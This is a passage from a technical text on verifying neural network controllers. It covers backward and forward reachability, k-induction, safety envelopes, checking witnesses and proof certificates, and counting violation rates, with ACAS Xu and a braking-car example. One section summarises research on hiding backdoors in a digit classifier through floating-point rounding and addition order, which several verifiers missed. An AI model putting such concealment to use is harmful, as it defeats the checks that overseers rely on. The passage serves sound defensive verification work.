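The compliant states that meet this condition form a small triangle with corners at about (0.952, 0.2), (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.25). The starting state (1, 0.22) lies inside it. Searching one more step back finds nothing new, because a car that has just braked is too slow to be in the triangle, and a car that has just held its speed already has a gap below 0.2.

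The search is now complete. The violating states fill 6% of the alert zone, and the triangle adds about 0.12%. From any other start in the zone, the car never enters a violating state, however long it drives.

The best-known backward analysis concerns ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues' proofs concern single advisories and leave open whether the resulting turns prevent collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked that under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, a pilot who follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to a network, so that a finite number of network runs covers every case. It then proceeds as follows:

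1. Divide the collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, into small parts.
2. For each part and each possible last advisory, compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the grid points that cover those earlier states, and keep the points where the network really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. Stop if none are left, or if the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range and counts as a start.

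The first attempt used 1,267,200 parts and usually found a collision in less than a minute. Rounding might have caused the collisions in the rounded system, so Bak and Tran replayed the starting states on the original networks, and the aircraft collided there too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network.

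Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the aircraft's own speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the method proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. This proof does not apply to the original networks, which receive unrounded states. A collision occurred with the original networks in control at 964.1 feet per second, just below the restricted range.

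Bak and Tran also measured how often random simulation finds collisions. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number that engineers once used to test the system. With both aircraft at the same altitude throughout, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When one aircraft was climbing or descending towards the other's altitude, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of such batches would contain none. The fastest aircraft to collide in these climbing or descending encounters flew at 343 feet per second, far below the 964.1 that the backward search found.

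### Some path or every path

So far, each starting state has led to a single run. If wind, road surface or a pilot's reaction can vary, one starting state has many possible runs, so the question "can this state lead to a violation?" has two meanings. A state "may lead to V" if at least one run from it enters V, and it "must lead to V" if every run does.

Suppose the road is slippery, so that braking lowers the speed by anything from 0.1 to 0.2. The car starts at (0.95, 0.22) and brakes. With full grip it reaches (0.75, 0.1725), where the margin is about 0.02, and if the grip stays good it brakes to a stop. With poor grip it reaches (0.85, 0.1725), where the margin is about −0.06, and holds its speed. A violation is therefore possible from this start but not certain. If the car starts at (1, 0.22), the margin after the first step is negative whatever the grip, so a violation is certain.

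A safety proof has to cover every run from every initial state, while a witness needs only one run that fails. The witness has to include the disturbances during that run as well as the initial state, because the initial state alone may not reproduce the failure.

The yearly competition for closed-loop tools, reported by Sasaki and colleagues, includes a VerticalCAS problem in which a pilot who receives an advisory can choose among several accelerations. Some tools cannot follow all these choices efficiently, so the rules also allow them to assume that the pilot always picks the middle value, or always the value that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA proved the requirement under the first assumption and found a violation under the second. The first result alone would have suggested that this starting condition was safe.

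Even a proof for a pilot who always moves closer covers only one run from each starting state, and a different acceleration now could lead the networks to give a worse advisory later. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof covers every acceleration within its limits. The violation does not contradict that proof, because the competition starts the encounter 25 seconds before the aircraft meet instead of 40. The competition also requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically during the next ten seconds, long before they could collide.

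### Joining the two directions

Errors in a forward analysis tend to grow with each step. Backward analysis is difficult because many inputs can give the same output, so a network can't simply be run backwards. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Its backward part works without inverting the network. A mixed-integer program considers all states in the operating range whose next state can lie in the target set, and finds the smallest and largest values of each state variable among them. These values define a box around the possible earlier states. The method then uses this box as the new operating range and repeats the calculation, which usually shrinks the box further.

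For the braking car, the box around the small triangle has twice the triangle's area. It includes (0.96, 0.24), from which the car keeps braking and stops safely. An overlap between the box and the starting states would therefore be inconclusive, as in the forward direction.

FABRIC splits the time it covers into a forward part and a backward part. To prove that the system avoids V, it has to show that no forward set overlaps V and that the last forward set overlaps none of the backward sets, which must contain every state that may lead to V. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it instead needs a backward set containing only states that must lead to the goal, and the last forward set has to lie entirely inside it.

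Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with a purely forward method on three systems, using a small, a medium and a large controller for each. The table shows the times in seconds for the large controllers.

| System | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, avoiding unsafe states | FABRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a spring and a rotating weight | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Simplified car | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
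| Aircraft orientation | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

For the car, FABRIC was about seven times as fast as a forward run on each property, although it covered only the last 3 of the 50 steps backwards. But FABRIC needs a separate run for each property, while one forward run settles both. Checking both properties with FABRIC is therefore 3.7 times as fast on the car but takes about twice as long on the aircraft. For the cart, the backward part takes more time than it saves.

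### Bounded model checking and k-induction

Another way to search over several steps is to encode them all in one query. Bounded model checking makes a copy of the network for each decision, links the copies through the equations of motion, and uses an ordinary verifier to look for a starting state from which the system reaches V within k steps. If the result is SAT, the verifier returns a complete run that reaches V. UNSAT proves that no such run exists within k steps.

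If the braking car starts with s between 0.9 and 1 and g between 0.2 and 0.3, the query for k = 0 is UNSAT because every starting state is compliant. The query for k = 1 is SAT, with (1, 0.22) as a possible witness. Each extra step adds another copy of the network, so ten decisions by an ACAS Xu network involve 3,000 ReLU units. No value of k gives a proof for unlimited time.

k-induction can give such a proof. It has two parts:

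1. Base case: from every allowed start, the first k states are compliant.
2. Induction step: whenever the system passes through k compliant states in a row, starting anywhere, the next state is compliant too.

If both hold, the first k states are compliant, so the next one is too, and so is every state after it. With k = 1, the induction step fails for the braking car because (1, 0.22) is compliant and its successor is not. But this does not show that the car can reach a violating state from its actual starting states. If it starts at a speed of at most 0.7, it never reaches (1, 0.22).

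With k = 2, the induction step succeeds. It could fail only if the second of two consecutive compliant states were in the small triangle, and no compliant state leads there. For starts with s between 0.5 and 0.7 and g between 0.4 and 0.5, the base case needs only the first two rows of the forward table. The base case and the induction step together prove that the car never violates the ordering from these starts, without computing the rest of the run.

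Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, used k-induction to show that a spacecraft makes progress towards a docking target. They required that after k steps either its distance from the target or its speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount. They could not require the distance to shrink at every step, since the spacecraft may have to move away first. Speed cannot fall forever, so the spacecraft must at some point move closer.

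The verifier proved this for all 71 parts of the region, with k between 1 and 12. The original network had failed in many parts for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried, and in one run the spacecraft moved steadily away before turning round. They therefore trained a much smaller network with a reward that encouraged direct approaches. The result does not prove that the spacecraft docks, because they did not establish whether it keeps getting closer once it has started to. They also tried forward reachability, backward reachability and a division into cells, but none worked. The cells formed loops that the verifier could not rule out, even after further division.

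### No method works for every system

A complete verifier can always find the answer eventually for a single network pass, but not for an unlimited number of steps. Schilling and Zimmermann proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) that this closed-loop query is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give a correct yes or no for every neural control system.

In their proof, Schilling and Zimmermann turn very simple computer programs into controllers. Each program has two counters and can only raise a counter, lower one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops. For each program, they build a ReLU network whose three inputs are the current line and the two counters, and whose three outputs are their values after one instruction. The plant only passes the outputs back as the next state.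 The system reaches the "stop" line exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm for the closed-loop query would also decide whether the program stops.

The network needs only whole-number weights and six hidden layers, and there is a single starting state. The difficulty therefore comes from letting the system run indefinitely with numbers that can grow without limit, not from complicated physics or infinitely many starting states. A system that stores its state in a fixed number of digits has finitely many states, so the query is decidable in principle, but there are usually far too many states to check.

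For some plants, the problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can find a witness whenever there is one but may run forever if there is none. Schilling and Zimmermann show this for plants that switch between several linear rules of motion, among others. Their procedure checks exactly whether the system can be in V after no steps, one step, two steps and so on. The braking car's motion is piecewise linear, so the procedure applies to it. For the safe starts the procedure would never stop, although 2-induction quickly proves that the car cannot reach V from them. Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but many individual systems can still be proved safe.

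### Unlimited time from single decisions

Control engineers have already proved general safety rules for many systems, and a neural controller can inherit such a proof. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, present a method for this called VerSAILLE. It needs two things: a control envelope, which is a rule specifying the allowed actions in each state, and an invariant, which is a set of safe states that the system cannot leave as long as it takes only allowed actions. The user or the existing literature supplies a proof of this. The method then derives an existence query about a single decision:

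Is there a state in the invariant where the network chooses an action that the envelope forbids?

If the answer is UNSAT, every decision keeps the system inside the invariant, so the system stays safe forever, and the verifier can show this without computing a run.

For the braking car, the invariant can be the set of states from which it can still stop in time. The envelope always allows braking, and it allows holding speed only if the car can still stop afterwards. From a speed of 0.8, stopping requires a gap of more than 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.1. At (0.8, 0.17) the controller violates the ordering, but the envelope permits its choice to hold speed because the gap falls only to 0.13. At (0.8, 0.13) the controller holds speed again and the gap falls to 0.09, which is too small for the car to stop in time. The query is therefore SAT, with (0.8, 0.13) as a witness.

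If the speed is limited to at most 0.6, the query becomes UNSAT, because the controller always brakes at those speeds. This proves that the car never collides from any start in this speed range with enough room to stop. A SAT answer does not prove that the car can collide, because the query covers all states in the invariant, including some that the system may never enter, and the envelope may forbid harmless actions.

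Envelopes for real vehicles usually contain products and squares, since stopping distance grows with the square of speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues developed a second method, Mosaic, which replaces each curved condition with linear bounds, divides the query into linear parts and passes them to an ordinary verifier. Some of the violations the verifier reports may be artefacts of the bounds. Each reported violation lies in a region where the network computes a single linear function, so Mosaic can replace the network with that function and check the original condition exactly.

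They applied both methods to a larger version of the VerticalCAS networks, using an envelope from earlier research and assuming that the intruder flies level. They checked eight networks, one for each previous advisory except "clear of conflict", and found that two were safe for unlimited time. Each proof took about 20 minutes, and one needed Mosaic's exact check because the linear bounds alone left false violations.

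For the other six networks, Mosaic listed every region with a counterexample, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. This took about four to five and a half hours, but the first counterexample appeared after two to 83 minutes. In one counterexample, the system tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The complete list is useful for retraining, or for deciding where a simpler controller should take over. The two safe results do not hold for intruders that climb or descend, because a partial check of those encounters found counterexamples for both networks.

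### What current tools can settle

In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on, four tools attempted 12 closed-loop benchmarks, including cars, aircraft, pendulums and spacecraft. CORA settled 21 of its 23 problems: it proved that 14 had no violation and found a violation in the other 7. Most took less than ten seconds, but the networks were small and the starting sets narrow. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA's proof covers only 40% of the intended range of each of the four state variables, or about 2.6% of the intended starting volume.

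The way a controller is trained can make the proof much easier. For a robot driving around an obstacle to a goal, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way, and had to split the starting set repeatedly. It took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller of the same size that was trained on sets of states instead of single points.

One of CORA's two open problems was a spacecraft docking benchmark with a speed limit. The simulated runs looked stable, but the over-approximation grew so large over the 40 seconds that CORA could not determine whether the spacecraft stays within the limit.

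## Checking an answer before relying on it

A verifier reads two files, one describing the network and the other describing the violation. Either file can differ from what the engineer intended, and the verifier itself can have bugs, so both SAT and UNSAT answers need checking. The engineer can check a witness by running the network once. To accept a proof, the engineer has to trust the verifier or check a certificate, which is a record of the reasoning that separate software can follow.

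### Checking a witness

An engineer who receives a witness can go through four steps:

1. Run the deployed controller on the state, in the number format and on the hardware that the machine uses, and compute the margin again.
2. Check whether the margin is clearly negative, or so close to zero that rounding could have changed its sign.
3. If the verifier used a simplified version of the network or of the machine's motion, repeat the run on the original.
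4. Find out whether the machine could ever receive these input values together.

The first step catches ordinary software faults. Agate, an entry in the 2026 verification competition, returned invalid witnesses because of a late bug in the code that processed them. Ladner and colleagues list 955 answers from Agate that were wrong or lacked a witness. The organisers ignore the scores a tool reports with its witness and recompute them from the input values, using one fixed version of the software.

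### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, which matters when the margin is close to zero. At (1, 0.2), both of the braking controller's scores are exactly 0.8, but the margin a computer calculates depends on the number format.

| Arithmetic | Margin at (1, 0.2) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | Tie |
| 64-bit floating point | about −1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Violation |
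| 32-bit floating point | about 6 × 10⁻⁸ | Braking ranks first |

These results assume that the computer adds s and g before it subtracts 1. If it subtracts 1 from s first, both formats give a tie.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the same witness could give different outputs on different hardware, so a violation could disappear when the organisers replayed it. They therefore scored the tools twice, first accepting only exact violations and then allowing an error of one millionth. With the tolerance, 433 more UNSAT answers counted as wrong, because more witnesses were valid and contradicted them. One tool, SobolBox, gave 382 of these answers.

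With a tolerance, the relaxed conditions can also have a solution when the original ones have none, so one tool may be right to report a proof while another is right to report a witness. As a compromise, the 2026 rules require the input values to lie exactly inside the region but allow a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the recomputed scores. If the scores meet the conditions only within that tolerance, the tool keeps its points, but its witness does not overturn another tool's proof.

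An engineer can often rule out rounding error by searching from the witness for a state with a clearly negative margin. At full speed, reducing the gap from 0.2 to 0.15 lowers the margin to −0.1, which is far too large to be a rounding error. If no state has a clearly negative margin, the two actions are practically tied, and the engineer has to decide whether a tie is acceptable.

Rounding can also create violations that the exact network does not have. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example with SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign divides x by |x| + 1, and in exact arithmetic its value never falls when x rises. But in 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375 and an input of 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic would prove the function monotonic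 and miss this violation.

Software verifiers, which analyse program code, can account for rounding, but they are not yet a practical alternative. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 examples of neural network code. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples and a wrong one on 3%.

### Spurious witnesses

A verifier that works with loose bounds can find a state that violates the ordering according to those bounds but not in the actual controller. On the strip where g is at least 0.3, the simplest linear bound on the braking controller's margin is lowest at (1, 0.3), where it is −0.1. The controller's real margin there is 0.2, so (1, 0.3) is a spurious counterexample. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses spurious counterexamples to choose the next cut, because they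 show where the bounds are too loose.

A correct verifier does not return a spurious state as its final answer. If a faulty one does, running the original network once on that state will expose the mistake. For a closed-loop witness, the engineer has to replay the whole run, as Bak and Tran did when they tested collisions from their rounded model on the original ACAS Xu networks. The engineer can then use a more detailed simulator or a test track to check whether the equations of motion were accurate enough.

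### Inputs that cannot occur together

The braking controller's margin is lowest at (1, 0), where the car is at top speed and already touching the obstacle. An engineer might reasonably ignore this state because braking can no longer prevent the collision. Even then, the controller still violates the ordering at (0.8, 0.1), an ordinary emergency where the margin is also negative.

In other controllers, a witness may combine values that are each possible but never occur together. Suppose a controller receives the car's current speed and its speed a tenth of a second earlier. If the query limits each speed only to its own range, the verifier may return a state in which the car went from standstill to top speed in that time. The engineer can add the condition that the two speeds differ by no more than the engine and brakes allow, then rerun the query.

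Nobody can write such conditions by hand for camera images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that steers an aircraft along a runway using an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image. A query about this controller has 128 inputs, and most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a runway.

The researchers trained a second network, called a generator, to produce plausible pictures. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −1 and 1 that represent other variation, such as how much of the dashed centre line is visible. They trained a third network to distinguish the generated pictures from the training pictures, and trained the generator to produce pictures that the third network misclassifies. Joining the generator to the controller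 gives a single network with four inputs, which existing verifiers can handle. The researchers proved that, for every picture the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and gets close to the centre within a few seconds.

The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator pictures of one 200-metre stretch of runway. To estimate how well it covers them, the researchers measured the distance from each training picture to the nearest picture that the generator can produce. One of their simplified generators produced too little variety, so a proof based on it would have covered fewer of the pictures that the aircraft might encounter. Even a generator that reproduces all its training data leaves out fog or rain if the data contain none.

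The ranges of the extra inputs matter too. A benchmark in the 2026 competition uses a joined network from this research but limits each of the two extra inputs to between −0.8 and 0.8, which covers only 64% of the area used in training.

A witness for a joined network needs one more check, because the generator may produce pictures that a real camera would not produce. The engineer should look at the generated picture and compare it with real ones taken from similar positions.

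### Narrowing the region after a witness

When a witness is unrealistic, the engineer can shrink the region to exclude it and repeat the query. Zangooei and colleagues allow this in diffRL, and it is reasonable if the excluded states are impossible. But an engineer who keeps shrinking the region will eventually get a proof for almost any controller.

Suppose an engineer dismisses each witness for the braking controller as unrealistic and raises the minimum gap by 0.05 each time.

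| Smallest gap in the region | Lowest margin | Remaining violations, as a share of the original zone | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 6% | SAT |
| 0.05 | −0.3 | 4.1% | SAT |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 2.5% | SAT |
| 0.15 | −0.1 | 1.1% | SAT |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% | UNSAT |

The controller is the same in every row. The final proof is correct, but it does not mean that the car is safe, because the final region still contains (1, 0.22), the start from which the car hits the obstacle.

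A restriction is easier to defend if its justification does not depend on the witness. Teuber and colleagues limit their queries to states that satisfy the invariant from a separate safety proof. When one car follows another, this excludes states in which they have already collided. The safety proof shows that the excluded states do not matter, whatever the verifier finds there.

For a reviewer to judge a narrowed region, the engineer should record:

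- every region tried, in order, with the answer for each
- the witness that led to each change, with its exact input values and recomputed margin
- the reason why those values cannot occur, with evidence such as a physical limit or a sensor's specification
- the result of a separate query on the removed states to which this reason does not apply
- what the machine does if it enters the removed part anyway, for example switch to a simpler controller.

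The separate query would have exposed the problem with the first cut in the table. The engineer could justify removing a gap of 0 because the car is already touching the obstacle. That reason does not apply to gaps between 0.01 and 0.05, and a query on those states returns SAT, so the cut removed real failures along with the impossible case.

Recorded data are weaker evidence than a physical limit. If a state is missing from the logs, it may just be rare.

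### Checking a proof

An UNSAT answer gives the engineer no state to rerun, so the checks have to cover the query, the network and the verifier.

An empty region passes every query, so a query with only the conditions on the state must first return SAT.

The engineer can check that the query describes a violation, not compliance, by running it on a controller that is certain to fail. Subtracting 2 from the braking score in a copy of the braking controller makes holding speed rank first in every state, so the query must return SAT for that copy. The same test can reveal differences in how tools parse a query. Ladner and colleagues note that the first version of VNN-LIB had no precisely defined syntax, so each tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different input. Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities, such as m(x) < 0.

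The verified network must also be the one that the machine runs. Retraining the network, storing its weights with fewer digits, or scaling its inputs differently can invalidate the proof. Comparing the scores of the verified and deployed networks on a large set of states will reveal most such differences.

Even identical weights can behave differently on different computers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this to hide backdoors in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Their simplest backdoor contains a unit that computes

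2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The result is 1 in exact and 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because rounding removes the 1. The researchers used this difference to switch the network between normal and wrong answers. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another backdoor depended on the order in which the computer adds numbers. On one graphics processor, accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the computer processed ten images at a time instead of one.

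Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks. All eight detected the easiest of three order-based backdoors, but all missed the hardest one and the backdoor based on precision. The hardest one never activated on the computers they tried, although other orders of addition would activate it. An attacker has to build such a network deliberately, so these results do not mean that ordinary networks depend this strongly on rounding. For an ordinary network, proving a stricter requirement, such as m(x) ≥ 0.001, leaves some room for rounding errors. To rule out a backdoor as well, a verifier would have to follow the deployed computer's precision and order of operations.

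### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers that are sound in theory can still give wrong answers because of programming errors. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported a proof for every problem in an image-recognition set, and no other tool found a violation. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of an issue with an external solver. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) points out that such errors are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answers.

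To test verifiers, researchers trained 26 networks with 206 planted violations. They trained each network to give a wrong answer at the planted inputs, but only by a small margin, and to resist gradient searches everywhere else. A verifier's initial search for a violation is therefore likely to fail, and if the verifier then reports a proof that none exists, the proof must be wrong. The tests exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

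The 2026 competition included 60 problems from this benchmark. Over the whole main track, Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect answers for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for PyRAT or Vibecheck. These counts include missing witnesses, so not every incorrect answer is a false proof.

Some tools also report UNSAT without a proof. SobolBox samples the network and searches for its extreme outputs, then reports UNSAT if the range it finds contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

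A second verifier can catch many errors if it does not share the faulty code. SuperSimple, for example, takes its bounds from the same library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both.

### Proof certificates

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that proving a mature verifier correct would be nearly infeasible because the software is large and complex. If the verifier produces certificates, only the much smaller program that checks them has to be correct.

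For example, the certificate for the strip where g is at least 0.3 first splits the states by whether the unit ReLU(s − g) is active. If it is inactive, the margin is at least 0.6. If it is active, the margin is 0.6 + p − s + g, where p = ReLU(s + g − 1). For the active case, the certificate lists four inequalities known to hold, with a multiplier for each.

| Inequality | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| p ≥ 0 | 1/2 |
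| p ≥ s + g − 1 | 1/2 |
| s ≤ 1 | 1/2 |
| g ≥ 0.3 | 3/2 |

Multiplying each inequality by its number and adding the results gives

p − s + g ≥ −0.55

so the margin is at least 0.05. Finding suitable multipliers may take a verifier a long time, but checking them takes only a few multiplications and additions. The certificate for a large network contains a list like this for every case the verifier had to examine.

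The checker can also make rounding errors. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) avoids such errors by writing the multipliers as exact fractions.

In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) extended Marabou to write certificates in a standard format. Carcara, an independent program, then checks them in exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally proved Carcara correct, but it is much smaller than the verifier. The table shows the outcomes for the UNSAT answers when PICID ran on 16 processor cores.

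| Problems | UNSAT answers | Valid proof | Proof with gaps | Invalid proof | Check not completed | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 110 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Safety of control systems | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 263 | 216 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 46 |
| Handwritten digits | 215 | 207 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Carcara finished checking 532 proofs and found 527 of them valid, or just over 99%. But there were 598 UNSAT answers in total, so only 88% had a valid proof. In 54 cases, PICID settled the query while simplifying it, a stage that its certificates do not cover.

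The certificates also helped expose a wrong answer. For one of the control systems, PICID reported UNSAT although Marabou had found a violation. PICID's proof had gaps at the steps where its numerical checks had failed, so the user could see which parts to distrust.

Producing and checking a proof takes extra time. For ACAS Xu, PICID needed 618 seconds on average to reach an UNSAT answer, and Carcara needed another 1,014 seconds on a single core to check the proof. PICID settled 155 of 180 queries with a limit of 90 minutes each. The tools that solved every ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 competition had less than two minutes for each, but they did not have to produce certificates.

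Smaller proofs are faster to check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier derived but that are unnecessary for the proof. The best method made proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, but added 7–20% to the verifier's running time.

Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, an engineer who needs a certificate may have to use a smaller network or a smaller region than the fastest verifiers can handle.

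## What one violating state says about overall behaviour

A confirmed witness proves that the ordering does not hold throughout the region. An engineer deciding whether to deploy, repair or replace the controller also needs to know how large the violating set is, how often the machine enters it, what damage follows, and whether another controller would do better. The engineer cannot learn any of this about the braking car from the state (1, 0), which would be a witness whether the controller failed in a millionth of the alert zone or in most of it.

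### Measuring the violating set

The usual measure of a violation's size is the violation rate, the share of the region's volume where the ordering fails. For the braking controller it is 6%, and the violating states are those with a gap g below 0.2 and a speed s above 0.6 + g.

For a larger network, nobody can find the violating set by inspecting the formula, but the exact counting method in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* can measure it. Marzari and colleagues repeatedly split any part of the region that contains both violating and complying states, until every part contains only one kind. The table shows how this narrows down the braking controller's violation rate when the splits alternate between speed and gap.

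| Side of the smallest squares | Wholly violating | Mixed | The rate lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0% | 25% | 0% and 25% |
| 1/4 | 0% | 12.5% | 0% and 12.5% |
| 1/8 | 3.1% | 7.8% | 3.1% and 10.9% |
| 1/16 | 4.7% | 3.9% | 4.7% and 8.6% |

The mixed squares lie along the edge of the violating set. Part of that edge is slanted, so no number of cuts removes them all. Marzari and colleagues therefore limit each input to a fixed number of decimals, which leaves finitely many states to count. With two decimals, the alert zone has 10,201 states, and 610 of them (5.98%) violate the ordering.

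Counting takes much longer with more inputs. Halving the mixed area takes about twice as many squares in two dimensions, but about 16 times as many boxes in the five dimensions of ACAS Xu. For networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, exact counting took between three and four hours with two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours with five. Counting also requires classifying every part of the input region, whereas a verifier checking whether a violating state exists can stop as soon as it finds one.

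Marzari and colleagues proved that the counting problem is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has, and a #P-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. The proof uses the same translation of logical formulas into networks that shows the existence query is NP-complete. Each way of making a formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a fast algorithm for counting violating inputs would also count the formula's solutions quickly.

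### A lower bound from coin tosses

CountingProVe, the approximate method that Marzari and colleagues propose, avoids examining most of the region:

1. Sample violating states in the current part, and cut the part at their median along one input, so that about half of them lie on each side.
2. Toss a coin to decide which side to keep, and discard the other.
3. After k cuts, when the remaining part is small enough, count its violating states exactly.
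4. Multiply the count by 2ᵏ to make up for the discarded sides, then divide it by a safety factor 2^β.
5. Repeat all this t times and keep the lowest result.

Suppose the method made just one cut through the alert zone and placed it badly, at g = 0.5. All the violations lie below the cut, so the estimate is 12% if the coin toss selects the lower half and 0% if it selects the upper half, which still averages to 6%. The average is correct wherever the cuts are made, because each violating state remains after k coin tosses with probability 1/2ᵏ, and multiplying by 2ᵏ cancels this out.

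The safety factor lowers the average to the true rate divided by 2^β. To overshoot the true rate, a single estimate must be more than 2^β times its own average, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most 1/2^β. The final result is too high only if all t estimates are too high. It is therefore a correct lower bound with probability at least

1 − 2^(−βt)

This guarantee holds even if the cuts are badly placed, but the bound is looser. With the cut at g = 0.5, the lowest of many estimates would almost certainly be 0%, which is correct but gives no information.

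For an upper bound, the method counts complying states in the same way and subtracts their share from 100%. Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350, so each bound holds with probability at least 99.2%. They give the same figure for the whole interval, but either bound can fail, so the guarantee that both hold is only about 98.4%.

Users can get a faster result by accepting a wider interval. On a network with a known rate of 55.22%, these settings took 34 minutes and gave an interval from 54.13% to 57.5%. With β = 1.5 and t = 5, the method took 32 seconds and gave an interval from 19.39% to 84.35%.

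### Violation rates for ACAS Xu

Marzari and colleagues applied CountingProVe to the ACAS Xu requirement that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. They report that 34 of the 45 networks fail it. These include network 3.3, but their own run of α,β-CROWN returned UNSAT for that network, meaning that no violation exists, so 33 would fit their evidence better. Katz and colleagues had reported violations in 35. For network 2.7, the violation rate is between 2.35% and 5.22%. Computing these bounds took four hours, while the exact method had not finished after 24.

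In *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023) later obtained exact rates for three of the other networks, using tighter bounds and a graphics processor to handle many parts at once. Each count took about 4.5 to 12.5 hours.

| Network | CountingProVe interval | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 2.35% to 5.22% | not computed |
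| 4.3 | 1.3% to 3.61% | 1.43% |
| 4.9 | 0.10% to 2.61% | 0.15% |
| 5.8 | 1.96% to 4.65% | 2.2% |

All three exact rates are close to the lower end of their intervals. Much of this is due to the safety factor, which at β = 0.02 reduces an estimate by about 1.4% of its value. This lowers a violation rate of 2% by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, but it lowers the complying share of 98% by about 1.4 points, which raises the upper end of the interval. The rate for network 2.7 is therefore probably closer to 2.35% than to 5.22%.

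At rates this high, plain sampling works better than CountingProVe. If 2.35% of states violate the ordering, 10,000 random states give a 99% confidence interval about 0.8 percentage points wide, and running a small network on them takes moments. CountingProVe's interval was 2.9 points wide, and it used samples of 3 million just to place its cuts. Both approaches have a small probability of being wrong.

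Verification becomes more useful when violations are very rare. For a small network with three inputs, Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli found no violations in a million random samples, while the exact method found a rate of 0.00012%. At that rate, a sample of this size would miss every violation about 30% of the time. CountingProVe does not help much either. Corsi and colleagues note that it performs poorly at rates below about 1%, where they switch to an exact method. For network 3.2, CountingProVe's interval starts at 0%, so it does not establish whether any violation exists.

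Other methods give bounds that are certain. The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) adds up the parts that a verifier has proved to be wholly violating or wholly complying, as in the table for the braking controller. It stops when the remaining uncertainty is small enough to answer the user's question. On an ACAS Xu robustness problem, their tool took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

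### From volume to frequency

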